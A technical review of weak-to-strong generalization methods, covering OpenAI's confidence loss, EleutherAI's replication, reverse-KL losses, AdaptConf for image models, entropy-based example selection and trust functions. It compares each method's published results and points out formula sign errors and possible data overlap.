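Earlier work on noisy labels had shown that students resist random errors better than systematic ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that used a large model's internal representation of science questions. Some teachers could use only part of the representation, while their students could use all of it and could therefore reproduce the teachers' rules exactly. These students barely improved on their teachers. Students trained on equally accurate labels with random errors were far more accurate than those labels. In a third test, random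 errors were added to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, recovering roughly that teacher's accuracy.

The researchers also built several sets of labels that had the same number of errors but placed them differently: at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those where a large model trained on true labels was least sure, or on those where it was confidently correct. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students quickly learned to copy errors that depended on question length, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. With a real weak model's errors, students often improved first and then began to copy the mistakes. The confidence loss reduced this copying.

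In the hardest test, the researchers made the teacher's answer trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that gave it, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR under plain training fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

Going by the formula, the loss gives so little protection because a student that can read the teacher's answer may learn to repeat it during the warm-up, while w is still low. Its own prediction is then the teacher's answer, and hardening that prediction reinforces the teacher's mistakes. This matters for the intended use, because a model that has read a lot of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human rater would say. In the main experiments, by contrast, larger students copied their teachers'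 errors less than smaller ones did, even without the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made their results look better than they would be with human teachers.

### Variants that did worse

The researchers tried several other ways to limit the teacher's influence. They did not fully tune all of them, so the comparisons are preliminary.

An **entropy penalty** rewards the student for being confident without first rounding its prediction. (The published formula has a sign that would reward uncertainty, presumably a misprint.) The penalty helped when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of the model. When they trained the whole model, it generally did worse than the hardened version, possibly because an entropy penalty can reinforce the teacher's answer, while a hardened prediction favours the student's own. The penalty also did badly when one answer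 was much more common than the other.

Another training target multiplies the teacher's and student's probabilities for each answer and rescales the products to sum to 1. If the teacher's probability for "yes" is 0.7 and the student's is 0.2, the products are 0.14 for "yes" and 0.24 for "no", so the target for "yes" is 0.37. This method beat plain training on two tasks but did much worse than the main loss. Unlike the hardened version, it always moves the student towards the answer the teacher favours, although very slowly if the student is confident of the opposite. It needs no threshold across a batch, so the researchers thought it might suit text generation.

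**Keeping only confident labels.** The student trained only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the teacher labeled most confidently. The teachers were usually well calibrated, so these labels were more accurate than the rest. But the filter helped only when the labels overall were very poor, at about 60% accuracy, and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. It discards at least 80% of the training data, and the remaining examples may be the ones the student would have got right anyway.

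A loss designed for noisy labels brought no improvement either, nor did stronger general limits on how far training could change the student.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI tested the method on open models, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 as the teacher and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the student. It used 25 datasets and excluded four on which every model was almost perfect. It set the maximum weight to 0.5 and measured how well the models ranked positive examples above negative ones, instead of their accuracy.

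The basic effect, students beating their teachers, appeared on all 21 remaining datasets. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of them. A one-sided t-test, which compares the average difference with its variation across datasets, gave p = 0.135, so a method with no real advantage would produce an average gain at least this large about one time in seven. A test based on the ranks of the differences gave p = 0.079.

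Counting only wins and losses would give a stronger result, since 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The weaker results of the other two tests suggest that the losses on the remaining five datasets were large compared with the typical gain. Two of the datasets are also versions of the same science questions, so together the 21 provide less evidence than 21 independent datasets would. The confidence loss most likely helps a little on most tasks and hurts by a larger amount on a few.

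EleutherAI's other attempts to correct the teacher did no better:

- An entropy penalty gave no convincing improvement.
- Neither did training only on examples where the student was unsure.
- Removing about 10% of the examples, chosen because simple classifiers built on the student's internal representation disagreed with the teacher, did worse than plain training. (Later filters have worked better, and *Trust Functions* (2026) describes one that learns when to trust the teacher.)
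- Relabelling the data with those classifiers did worse too.
- Relabelling it with the trained student, and then training a fresh copy on the new labels, gave no consistent gain over two rounds.

EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, and that the confidence loss may need larger models. Assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that compute grows with the square of model size, it estimated that its own student and teacher would fall in a region of OpenAI's charts where the loss has little effect. On the same assumptions, the student used only about 250 times as much compute as the teacher, compared with millions of times as much in OpenAI's most successful case.

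This reply is reasonable, because OpenAI's own results predict a small effect for such a pair. It also means the replication cannot confirm the jump from 25% to nearly 80%. The evidence for that jump still comes only from one company's private models.

Later tests with somewhat larger open models gave mixed results. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained students of up to 14 billion parameters to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. On HH-RLHF, where the label shows which reply people preferred, the confidence loss improved accuracy for all six pairs of models. The gains were 1.3 and 1.7 points for the 14B students and at most 0.35 for the others. On CAI-Harmless, where the label shows which reply is less harmful, it reduced accuracy for five of the six pairs, including both with 14B students. A larger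 student was therefore not enough to make the method work, although the gaps between teacher and student were all much smaller than OpenAI's largest. Xu and colleagues add that the warm-up needs careful tuning, perhaps because that is when the teacher can still change the student's answers.

### Reversing the KL divergence

Another way to limit a weak teacher's influence is to change the loss itself. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual divergence, KL(q‖p), with the reverse, KL(p‖q), which needs no weight w. The usual divergence heavily penalises the student for giving a low probability to any answer that the teacher rates as possible, so the student has to cover all of those answers. The reverse mainly penalises the student for favouring answers that the teacher rates as unlikely. The student can therefore concentrate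 on the teacher's most confident answers and ignore its small probabilities, which may be noise.

With two answers, the effect is easiest to see in the gradients. Let s be the student's log-odds for A and s_q the teacher's. The gradients with respect to s are:

- usual KL: p − q
- reverse KL: p(1 − p)(s − s_q)
- reverse cross-entropy: −p(1 − p)s_q

Reverse cross-entropy is the reverse KL divergence plus the student's entropy. The table shows the gradients for a teacher that gives A a probability of 0.7. A negative gradient means training raises the student's probability of A.

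| Student's probability of A | Usual KL | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.36 | −0.14 |
| 0.01 | −0.69 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Where the student settles | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the student is nearly certain, so a reverse loss hardly changes a confident student's prediction. At p = 0.01, reverse KL has the same effect as the usual loss with a trust weight of about 0.92 on the student's own predictions. At p = 0.2, the equivalent weight is about 0.29. Reverse KL therefore acts like a weight that adjusts to each example without having to be chosen. No weight between 0 and 1 can reproduce its effect when the student is undecided and the teacher is very confident. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.99, for example, the reverse gradient is more than twice the usual one.

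Reverse cross-entropy goes further, because it trains the student to put all its probability on the teacher's top answer, even if the teacher gives that answer only slightly more probability than the others. This makes the method robust when the teacher ranks the answers well but has low confidence. Xu and colleagues moved the teacher's probabilities close to 0.5 without changing its top answer. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate, while the accuracy of those trained with ordinary cross-entropy fell quickly.

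Yao and colleagues tested the reverse losses on the same two kinds of preference data, with 4,000 teacher-labelled examples of each. Among GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat ordinary KL in all 12 comparisons, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. Among Pythia models, another open family, the reverse losses won in only 7 of 12. The researchers suggest that the Pythia teachers' labels contained less noise for the reverse losses to remove. Their main argument concerns noise in the probabilities of several wrong answers, but these tasks had only two possible answers, so the experiments do not test it directly.

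They also combined reverse cross-entropy with OpenAI's confidence term, at a weight of 0.2. They kept the weight low because a threshold based on each batch is unstable when batches have only 16 examples. The combination beat the ordinary confidence loss on CAI-Harmless, but the confidence term itself helped only slightly.

The larger Qwen models in Xu and colleagues' experiments give a less favourable picture. The table shows percentage accuracy.

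| Data | Teacher → student | Ordinary cross-entropy | Confidence loss | Reverse cross-entropy | Loss chosen per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | 1.8B → 7B | 96.45 | 96.40 | 95.93 | 96.75 |
| CAI-Harmless | 1.8B → 14B | 96.03 | 95.65 | 94.93 | 96.08 |
| CAI-Harmless | 7B → 14B | 96.48 | 96.13 | 95.75 | 96.58 |
| HH-RLHF | 1.8B → 7B | 68.45 | 68.80 | 69.08 | 69.20 |
| HH-RLHF | 1.8B → 14B | 66.03 | 67.73 | 67.45 | 69.20 |
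| HH-RLHF | 7B → 14B | 67.90 | 69.20 | 69.13 | 69.78 |

Reverse cross-entropy and the confidence loss both helped on HH-RLHF, where accuracy was low, and hurt on CAI-Harmless, where accuracy was already high. The last column shows the results of using reverse cross-entropy only for examples where the teacher has low confidence, and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. This combination beat ordinary cross-entropy alone in all 12 pairs that the researchers tested, including six with GPT-2 models, though sometimes by less than 0.1 points. This suggests that the best loss depends on the example, and that the teacher's confidence can be used to choose it.

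*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of losses. Losses that included reverse KL consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. When the researchers corrupted 10% to 40% of the teacher's labels, the Hellinger distance was the most robust. The best loss therefore also depends on how noisy the labels are, which a developer without true labels would have to guess.

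### Limits set by the teacher

Theoretical work from 2025 asks how far any student can improve on its teacher. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured each model's error by its average KL divergence from the truth, and proved that

|student's error − teacher's error| ≤ C·√D

where D is the average of KL(q‖p), the disagreement between teacher and student, and C is a constant. Ordinary training makes D as small as possible, so the more successful it is, the closer the student's error comes to the teacher's. A student can do much better than its teacher only by disagreeing with it. The bound applies in both directions, so disagreement can also make the student worse.

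A similar bound holds for calibration. For questions with two answers, the student's average calibration error can differ from the teacher's by at most √(1 − e^(−D)). When the two models agree closely, with D = 0.01, this is about 0.10. The GPT-2 teacher in the experiments had a calibration error of 0.042, so the bound would put its student's error between 0 and about 0.14. The bound shows that a student that closely copies its teacher will have similar calibration, but it is too loose to predict a particular student's error.

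Experiments with longer training were consistent with both results. As students trained for more epochs, their accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the teacher's. GPT-2-XL even became less accurate than its much smaller teacher, which scored 90.95%.

The analysis of reverse KL in weak-to-strong training shows that, under stronger assumptions, the student's error is guaranteed to be at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between them, KL(p‖q). If the teacher's error is 0.40 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error cannot exceed 0.30. The proof requires that the student could represent the truth exactly, and that any average of two possible students is also a possible student. Training only the last layer of a network comes close to meeting the second condition, but Xu and colleagues point out that the softmax function normally breaks it. In the GPT-2 experiments,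 students trained with reverse losses matched or beat their teachers in 10 of 12 settings but did worse in the other two, so the guarantee does not always hold in practice.

Xu and colleagues derived a similar inequality without these assumptions, but with an extra error term. They conclude that confident students are more likely to outperform their teachers, which supports OpenAI's approach. However, the extra term depends partly on how far the student's predictions are from the truth. Making a student more confident of a wrong answer can increase this term, so the result does not show that greater confidence always helps.

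### When the student is wrong

The main danger of the confidence loss is that it can entrench a student's errors. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.95 while the student gives it 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's prediction becomes a "no". If that prediction has a weight of w = 0.75, the target for "yes" is only 0.24, so the loss pushes a nearly undecided student away from a confident, correct teacher. Reverse KL would instead pull the student strongly towards the teacher. If the student were confidently wrong, giving "yes" a probability of 0.01, the confidence loss would still leave it with the wrong answer, and reverse KL would correct it only slowly.

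OpenAI's results show some evidence of this problem. The loss helped little or did harm on datasets where larger models eventually do worse than smaller ones, even with true labels. On such tasks, the student's own prediction is a poor replacement for the teacher's.

Misleading patterns in the data create a related risk. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise water birds by the water behind them and then fail on the minority photographed on land. In one setting that *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines, the student's most confident predictions were nearly always correct, but they came almost entirely from the majority group. The confidence loss hardens every prediction, including the uncertain ones for the minority, and gives them all the same weight.

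The loss also falls in the same way whether the student becomes more certain of a right answer or a wrong one, so developers cannot use it to tell when the student is becoming more confident in errors. EleutherAI argues that developers would need a separate set of test questions with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision can provide.

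## Adaptive confidence: a separate weight for each image

OpenAI's confidence loss gives the student's own prediction the same weight whether the student is nearly certain or almost undecided. *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed AdaptConf, a version for image models that computes a separate weight for each image from the student's current output.

### How AdaptConf sets the weight

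AdaptConf keeps the form of the confidence loss but replaces the fixed weight w with a separate weight for each image, w(x), which Guo and colleagues write as β(x). The student's hardened prediction and the teacher's label can both be wrong, so they use confidence to choose the one more likely to be right. When the student's soft prediction is close to its hardened one, the student is confident, and the weight should favour its answer over the teacher's.

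The published formula for the weight is

w(x) = exp(H(p̂, p)) / [exp(H(p̂, p)) + exp(H(q̂, p))]

where p̂ is the student's hardened prediction and q̂ the teacher's. Both cross-entropies use the student's probabilities p, so the teacher's own confidence has no effect on the weight. A teacher that gives its top answer a probability of 0.99 gets the same trust as one that gives the same answer 0.3. *Adaptive Conformal Guidance for Learning Under Uncertainty* takes the other approach and adjusts the influence of a teacher, or any other source of guidance, according to how uncertain that guidance is.

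### The sign in the formula

The formula as printed does the opposite of what Guo and colleagues intend. The cross-entropy with a hard label is −log of the probability of that answer, so its exponential is 1 divided by the probability. Let a be the student's probability for its own top answer, and b its probability for the teacher's top answer. Then

w(x) = (1/a) / (1/a + 1/b) = b / (a + b)

Since b cannot be larger than a, the weight cannot exceed 0.5, and it falls towards 0 as the student becomes more confident that the teacher is wrong. A minus sign before each cross-entropy would change the weight to a/(a + b), which is never below 0.5 and rises towards 1 in the same situation.

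| Student's probability for its own answer (a) | Student's probability for the teacher's answer (b) | Weight as printed | Weight with minus signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 (same answer) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The version with minus signs resembles the per-example weight of Arazo and colleagues, which also rises when the student assigns the given label a low probability. But their weight is close to 0 when that probability is high, while in this version the student's own prediction always makes up at least half of the target.

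The two versions can move the student in opposite directions. In the earlier example with two answers, the teacher gives A a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2. The printed formula gives w = 0.2 and a target of 0.56 for A, so the student moves towards the teacher. If the software recomputes the weight at every step, the student settles at 0.41, close to undecided. The version with minus signs gives w = 0.8 and a target of 0.14, so the student moves away from the teacher.

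That last result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. With two answers and minus signs, the target for the teacher's answer is always b times the teacher's probability for it, which is below b unless the teacher is certain. With more answers, the logit gap between the student's top answer and the teacher's still never shrinks. A weak teacher could therefore correct the student on a disputed image only indirectly, through what the student learns from other images or true labels.

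Guo and colleagues' description of their experiments does not make clear which version they ran. They examined the weights at four stages of training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that more and more images had a weight of exactly 0.5. They interpret this as the student coming to agree with the teacher's correct answers. Both versions give 0.5 whenever the two models agree, so the finding is consistent with either.

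The temperature setting doesn't distinguish the versions either. A temperature T raises the ratio a/b to the power 1/T before the weight is computed, so a high T brings every weight closer to 0.5. In the last row of the table, T = 8 would give a weight of 0.41 as printed and 0.59 with minus signs.

The code that Guo and colleagues released would show which sign they used. Until the sign is known, the results could support trusting the student either most or least when it confidently disagrees with the teacher. Later comparisons that include this loss as a baseline, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), have the same problem if they copy the printed formula.

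### Results on images

Most of these experiments also trained the student on true labels, unlike OpenAI's. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of the pairs. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and iNaturalist has photographs of different species.

| Data, teacher → student | Labels | Teacher | Student on true labels alone | Ordinary distillation | Fixed weight | AdaptConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
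| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNet-V1 → WRN-40-2 | True and teacher's | 72.40 | 77.20 | 78.02 | 77.92 | 78.55 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 → ResNet50 | True and teacher's | 66.85 | 80.43 | 78.64 | 80.75 | 80.98 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 → ResNet34 | True and teacher's | 69.75 | 73.47 | 73.68 | 73.80 | 74.16 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 → ViT-B | True and teacher's | 80.36 | 83.53 | 83.62 | 83.70 | 83.86 |
| iNaturalist, ResNet101 → ViT-B | True and teacher's | 67.42 | 75.28 | 75.60 | 75.90 | 76.03 |
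| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 → ResNet50 | Teacher's only | 66.85 | 80.43 | 73.32 | 74.48 | 74.67 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 → ViT-B | Teacher's only | 80.36 | 83.53 | 82.32 | 82.38 | 82.51 |
| iNaturalist, ResNet101 → ViT-B | Teacher's only | 67.42 | 75.28 | 71.57 | 71.73 | 71.99 |

Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that the approach beats fine-tuning strong models on whole datasets. This was true only when the student also had the true labels. In all seven runs with the teacher's labels alone, the student beat its teacher but did worse than the same model trained on true labels. For MobileNet-V2 and ResNet50, the PGR was 0.48 with ordinary distillation, 0.56 with the fixed weight and 0.58 with AdaptConf.

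The researchers also added two kinds of label noise to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One replaced labels at random, and the other replaced them with labels from similar classes, such as dog for cat. On CIFAR-100, AdaptConf beat the student trained without a teacher by 0.81 points with similar-class noise and by 0.44 points with random noise. On CIFAR-10, it scored 93.69% and 96.13%, the same as the student without a teacher. Two matches to the second decimal are odd for averages over three runs, and at face value they mean that the teacher added nothing. Ordinary distillation beat the fixed-weight loss in three of the four noise settings.

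In few-shot learning, where a model must recognise new classes from one or five examples, the published table lists gains of 2.6 to 3.4 points over the student alone, but the gains calculated from the accuracies in the same table are only 0.5 to 1.4 points.

### How much the per-image weight contributes

AdaptConf beat the fixed-weight loss in all 34 published comparisons of top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct. The margin was between 0.1 and about 0.6 points in 32 of them, and about one point in the two with noisy CIFAR-10 labels. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, the margin averaged 0.28 points over 16 comparisons, or 28 of the 10,000 images in the validation set. The published tables don't show how much results varied between runs, so any one of these margins could be due to chance. A method with no real advantage would be very unlikely to win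 every time, although the comparisons are not independent because they share datasets and models.

Adding the student's own prediction made more difference than adjusting its weight for each image. In the same 16 comparisons, switching from ordinary distillation to the fixed-weight loss improved accuracy by 0.51 points on average. The largest gain, 2.11 points, came with MobileNet-V2 as the teacher and ResNet50 as the student, when the student also had true labels. In that setting, every method that left out the student's predictions did worse than training without a teacher. Guo and colleagues suggest that the student's predictions reduce the bias of a very weak teacher.

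Even if AdaptConf is really more accurate than the fixed weight, that would not show that the weight has to suit each image. AdaptConf also changes the average weight and how it develops during training, so a better fixed value or a schedule might do as well. Guo and colleagues tried fixed weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and AdaptConf temperatures from 0.1 to 8. AdaptConf had higher average accuracy, and its accuracy depended less on the setting. That is a practical advantage, but it follows partly from the formula. At any temperature, the weight is 0.5 for images on which the models agree and stays on one side of 0.5 for the rest, while the fixed weights covered almost the whole possible range.

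A more direct test would shuffle AdaptConf's weights among the images in each batch. The average and spread of the weights would stay the same, but each weight would no longer depend on the image it was applied to. If accuracy also stayed the same, the per-image signal would be unnecessary.

Similar caution applies to small margins in related work. Xu and colleagues, whose loss adapts to the teacher's confidence instead, tried several settings of that loss and reported the best result. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such settings, so picking the best of several could alone explain some of the wins by less than 0.1 points.

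A single weight shared by all images can also be useful. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* describes a method that adds a weak teacher's loss early in training and turns it off once the student has overtaken the teacher. On ImageNet, the student reached 65% accuracy in 4.8 times fewer epochs than without the teacher. This gain is in training speed, however, and the method needs a way to tell when the student is ahead.

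### Retraining on the student's most confident examples

A student's confidence can also determine which examples it trains on. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* selects examples this way for data with misleading patterns. These patterns cause problems when the teacher's and student's training data contain different proportions of the minority group, such as water birds photographed on land.

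Let c be the minority's share of the labelled data that trained the teacher, and d its share of the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student. The researchers analysed a linear regression. In the simplest case, the student has unlimited data and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. On a test set with equal groups, their errors are then proportional to

- teacher: k + m(0.5 − c)²
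- student: 1 + m(d − c)²

Here m measures how far apart the groups are in the teacher's representation, and k is one more than the number of dimensions the teacher uses to represent the group, so k is at least 2. If c = d, the student always beats its teacher. With c = 0.4, d = 0.1 and k = 2, the teacher's error is 2 + 0.01m and the student's is 1 + 0.09m, so the student does worse once m exceeds 12.5, however many images the teacher labels.

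Balancing only the student's data can therefore backfire. The researchers confirmed this on four image benchmarks: when the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, a more balanced set for the student reduced its gain over the teacher. Their remedy, which doesn't require anyone to know which group an image belongs to, has three steps:

1. Train the student on the teacher's labels in the ordinary way.
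2. Keep only the images on which the student's prediction has the lowest entropy.
3. Train the student again on the teacher's labels for those images, with the generalized cross-entropy loss (1 − bʳ)/r.

In this loss, b is the student's probability for the teacher's label and r is a number between 0 and 1. The loss multiplies the ordinary gradient by bʳ, which has the same effect as holding the student's soft prediction fixed and giving it a trust weight of w = 1 − bʳ. With r = 0.7, w is 0.88 when b = 0.05 and 0.07 when b = 0.9. The teacher therefore has the most influence where the student already agrees with it confidently. Removing an image altogether is equivalent to setting w = 1.

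The researchers tested the method on pairs drawn from five pretrained image models, training only the last layer. They tried both kinds of mismatch, a balanced teacher with unbalanced data for the student and the reverse. The table shows the average relative improvement over ordinary training on the teacher's labels, so an improvement of 7% would raise an accuracy of 80% to 85.6%.

| Benchmark | Features that usually occur together | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
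|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird and background | 7.02% | 21.14% |
| BFFHQ | Age and gender | 4.32% | 3.81% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog, and indoor or outdoor scene | 7.50% | 7.73% |
| ImageNet-9 | Object and background | 11.73% | – |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of benchmark, model pair and type of mismatch. It fell by 1.4% to 3.5% in the other three, which all involved a model called MAE and a teacher trained on unbalanced data.

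Unlike the AdaptConf experiments, these test the per-example signal itself. Retraining on all the images instead of only those with the highest confidence lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the mismatch. Replacing the generalized loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5 points. The first result is much stronger evidence than AdaptConf's that the choice of examples matters, but it comes from data built around a known pattern of errors.

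Besides finding reliable labels, the selection can change the mix of groups in the student's data. When the teacher's data were unbalanced and the student's balanced, it removed a larger fraction of the minority images, which brought the student's data closer to the teacher's. Some of the benefit in that case probably comes from this change, so the selection may help less when the two models' data already match.

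## Predicting which teacher labels are correct

Confidence and training loss are indirect signals because neither measures whether a label is right. A developer who has true labels for some questions can use them to train a separate predictor of correctness, then apply it to the other questions. *Trust Functions* predicts whether the teacher is right and drops the labels that are probably wrong. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* predicts whether the student can answer a question and, if so, replaces the teacher's label with the student's answer.

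### How a trust function works

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. This list can contain information about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence doesn't show. A trust function is a small neural network that takes one of the teacher's hidden states and gives a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the teacher's answer is correct. The method has four steps:

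1. The teacher answers the questions in a labelled source dataset, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The trust function learns to predict these marks from the hidden state in the teacher's last layer at the last token of its answer.
3. The teacher labels a target dataset that has no true labels, and the trust function scores each label.
4. The student trains on the n labels with the highest scores, as if they were all correct.

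In the mixed target, w(x) is 0 for the labels the developer keeps and 1 for the rest. Scoring takes little extra compute because the teacher already computes the hidden states when it produces the labels.

The choice of hidden state strongly affects how well the score separates correct labels from wrong ones. The researchers measured this on chess puzzles with AUC, the probability that a correct label scores higher than a wrong one (0.5 is chance). The standard input gave an AUC of 0.956. Using the first layer instead of the last lowered it to 0.765, and averaging over all the tokens of the answer lowered it to 0.770. Using the last token of the puzzle, before the teacher had written its move, gave 0.744. A score from that position can reflect how hard the puzzle is but not the move the teacher then wrote, so much of the signal seems to concern the particular answer.

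In the same tests, the AUC also rose with the number of labelled examples, from 0.759 with 100 to 0.842 with 1,000 and 0.956 with 50,000.

### Accuracy on new data

The main experiments covered general knowledge, mathematics and chess, with teachers of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In general knowledge and mathematics, the source and target data came from different datasets, but the questions had the same form.

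| Task and teacher | Source data → target data | AUC | Kept labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU → five other multiple-choice sets | 0.92 | 98% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | MATH → the harder OMNI-MATH | 0.83 | 69% |
| Mathematics, Gemma3-1B | GSM8K → the harder MATH | 0.84 | 95% |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B | Lichess puzzles → other Lichess puzzles | 0.91 | 95% |

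The general-knowledge figure averages very different results. The AUC was at least 0.997 on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, but only 0.851 on SciQ and 0.761 on SocialIQA. Near-perfect scores on unfamiliar questions are suspicious, and the trust function may have trained on some of them. MMLU's auxiliary training set includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, according to a copy of MMLU's description, GitCode's *cais mmlu*. It has 99,842 questions according to TensorFlow's *hendrycks test*, which matches the roughly 100,000 labelled examples that *Trust Functions* attributes to MMLU.

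This doesn't prove an overlap, but an overlap would also explain why the trust function trained on MMLU surprisingly had a higher average AUC (0.921) than those trained on labelled questions from the target datasets themselves (0.817). The researchers attribute the difference to MMLU having more data.

Transfer failed when the kind of task changed. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of 0.556 on multiple-choice questions, barely above chance.

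### What students gained

The researchers measured success by recovery, the student's improvement divided by the improvement it would have made with the same number of true labels. OLMo2-7B, for example, scored 65.1% on general knowledge before training, 73.7% after training on trusted labels and 73.8% after training on true ones, so its recovery was 8.6/8.7, or 99%. Unlike PGR, recovery measures improvement from the student's own accuracy before training.

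The table compares ways of choosing the labels for some of the students. A reward model is a separate model trained to score answers.

| How the labels were chosen | General knowledge, OLMo2-7B | General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Chess, OLMo2-13B | Chess, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.1 | 79.4 | 10.9 | 0 | 0 |
| At random | 69.3 | 86.0 | 19.6 | 38.3 | 38.1 |
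| Teacher's probability for its answer | 69.2 | 85.7 | 20.7 | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| The same, after five solved examples | 72.0 | 86.5 | – | – | – |
| Confidence the teacher states in words | – | – | 18.7 | 38.7 | 33.4 |
| Agreement between two teachers | 70.9 | 85.1 | – | – | – |
| Reward model | 68.8 | 86.1 | 23.3 | – | – |
| Trust function | 73.7 | 87.1 | 22.0 | 41.5 | 44.1 |
| True labels | 73.8 | 87.0 | 22.9 | 54.5 | 39.9 |

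On general knowledge, recovery ranged from 93% to 114% across eight students. For five of them, the difference between using trusted labels and true labels was not statistically significant. One student did significantly better with trusted labels than with true labels, and two did significantly worse.

The strongest alternative to trust functions was filtering labels by the teacher's confidence, measured after the teacher had seen five solved examples. Confidence did better here than earlier work suggested, since OpenAI had found that filtering by it helped only when the labels were very poor. Trust functions beat this filter by an average of 1.3 points on ARC and OpenBookQA, where the source and target questions may overlap, but by only 0.2 points on SciQ and SocialIQA. When the target questions don't overlap with the source questions, a trust function may be little better than a good measure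 of confidence.

**Mathematics.** The students trained by reinforcement learning on OMNI-MATH problems and took a test of problems from AIME, an American competition. Recovery was 89% to 93% for four pairs of models, but random selection already recovered 73% to 85%. One reason for caution is that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards in training are spurious. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a Llama student, which is less prone to this. Its accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.0% with randomly chosen labels and rose to 51.1% with trusted ones, against 51.7% with true labels. This is the clearest evidence in the mathematics experiments that the filter itself helps. (These accuracies give a recovery of 89%, slightly below the published 92%.)

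A reward model specialised in mathematics did better than the trust function for one pair and slightly worse for another. The reward model has 72 billion parameters, far more than any of the teachers or students.

The Qwen3 teacher found the right move in only 6.9% of chess puzzles, yet its largest student reached 44.1% with trusted labels and 39.9% with true ones. The OLMo2 teacher found the right move in 28.5%, but its larger students did much worse with trusted labels than with true ones. OLMo2-7B reached 41.2% instead of 52.9%, and OLMo2-13B reached 41.5% instead of 54.5%.

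*Trust Functions* attributes this to OLMo2 being less reliable at chess. However, 93% of the kept OLMo2 labels were correct, not much lower than the 95% for Qwen3. Another possible explanation is that the filter favours easy puzzles. The OLMo2 students gained more from true labels than the Qwen3 students did, so they may have lost more when the filter removed hard puzzles.

### Why trusted labels can beat true ones

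Filtering changes both which questions the student sees and how many labels are wrong. On chess, the trust function for the Qwen3 teacher selected puzzles with lower difficulty ratings than the dataset average. The researchers separated these effects with two controls, one using random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty and the other using the trusted puzzles with correct moves in place of the teacher's. All scores are percentages for Qwen3 students.

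| Puzzles | Moves | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Teacher's | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random, same difficulty as trusted | Teacher's | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Trusted | Teacher's | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Trusted | True | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random | True | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

Matching the difficulty helped the two smaller students and slightly hurt the two larger ones, so easier puzzles alone don't explain the gains. But the teacher is so weak that most of the moves in that control were wrong. The control therefore doesn't measure how much easy puzzles help when their labels are correct. Training on random easy puzzles with correct moves would have tested this.

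The last two rows show the effect of puzzle choice when every move is correct. The 14B student scored 3.7 points higher with the trusted puzzles than with random ones, which accounts for most of its advantage over ordinary training on true labels. The 1.7B student scored 1.8 points higher with the trusted puzzles, but the 4B and 8B students each scored about a point lower.

Replacing the teacher's moves with the dataset's true moves on the trusted puzzles lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points, although it changed only 4.7% of the labels. Some positions have more than one good move. Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human player, often rated the teacher's "wrong" move above the one in the dataset.

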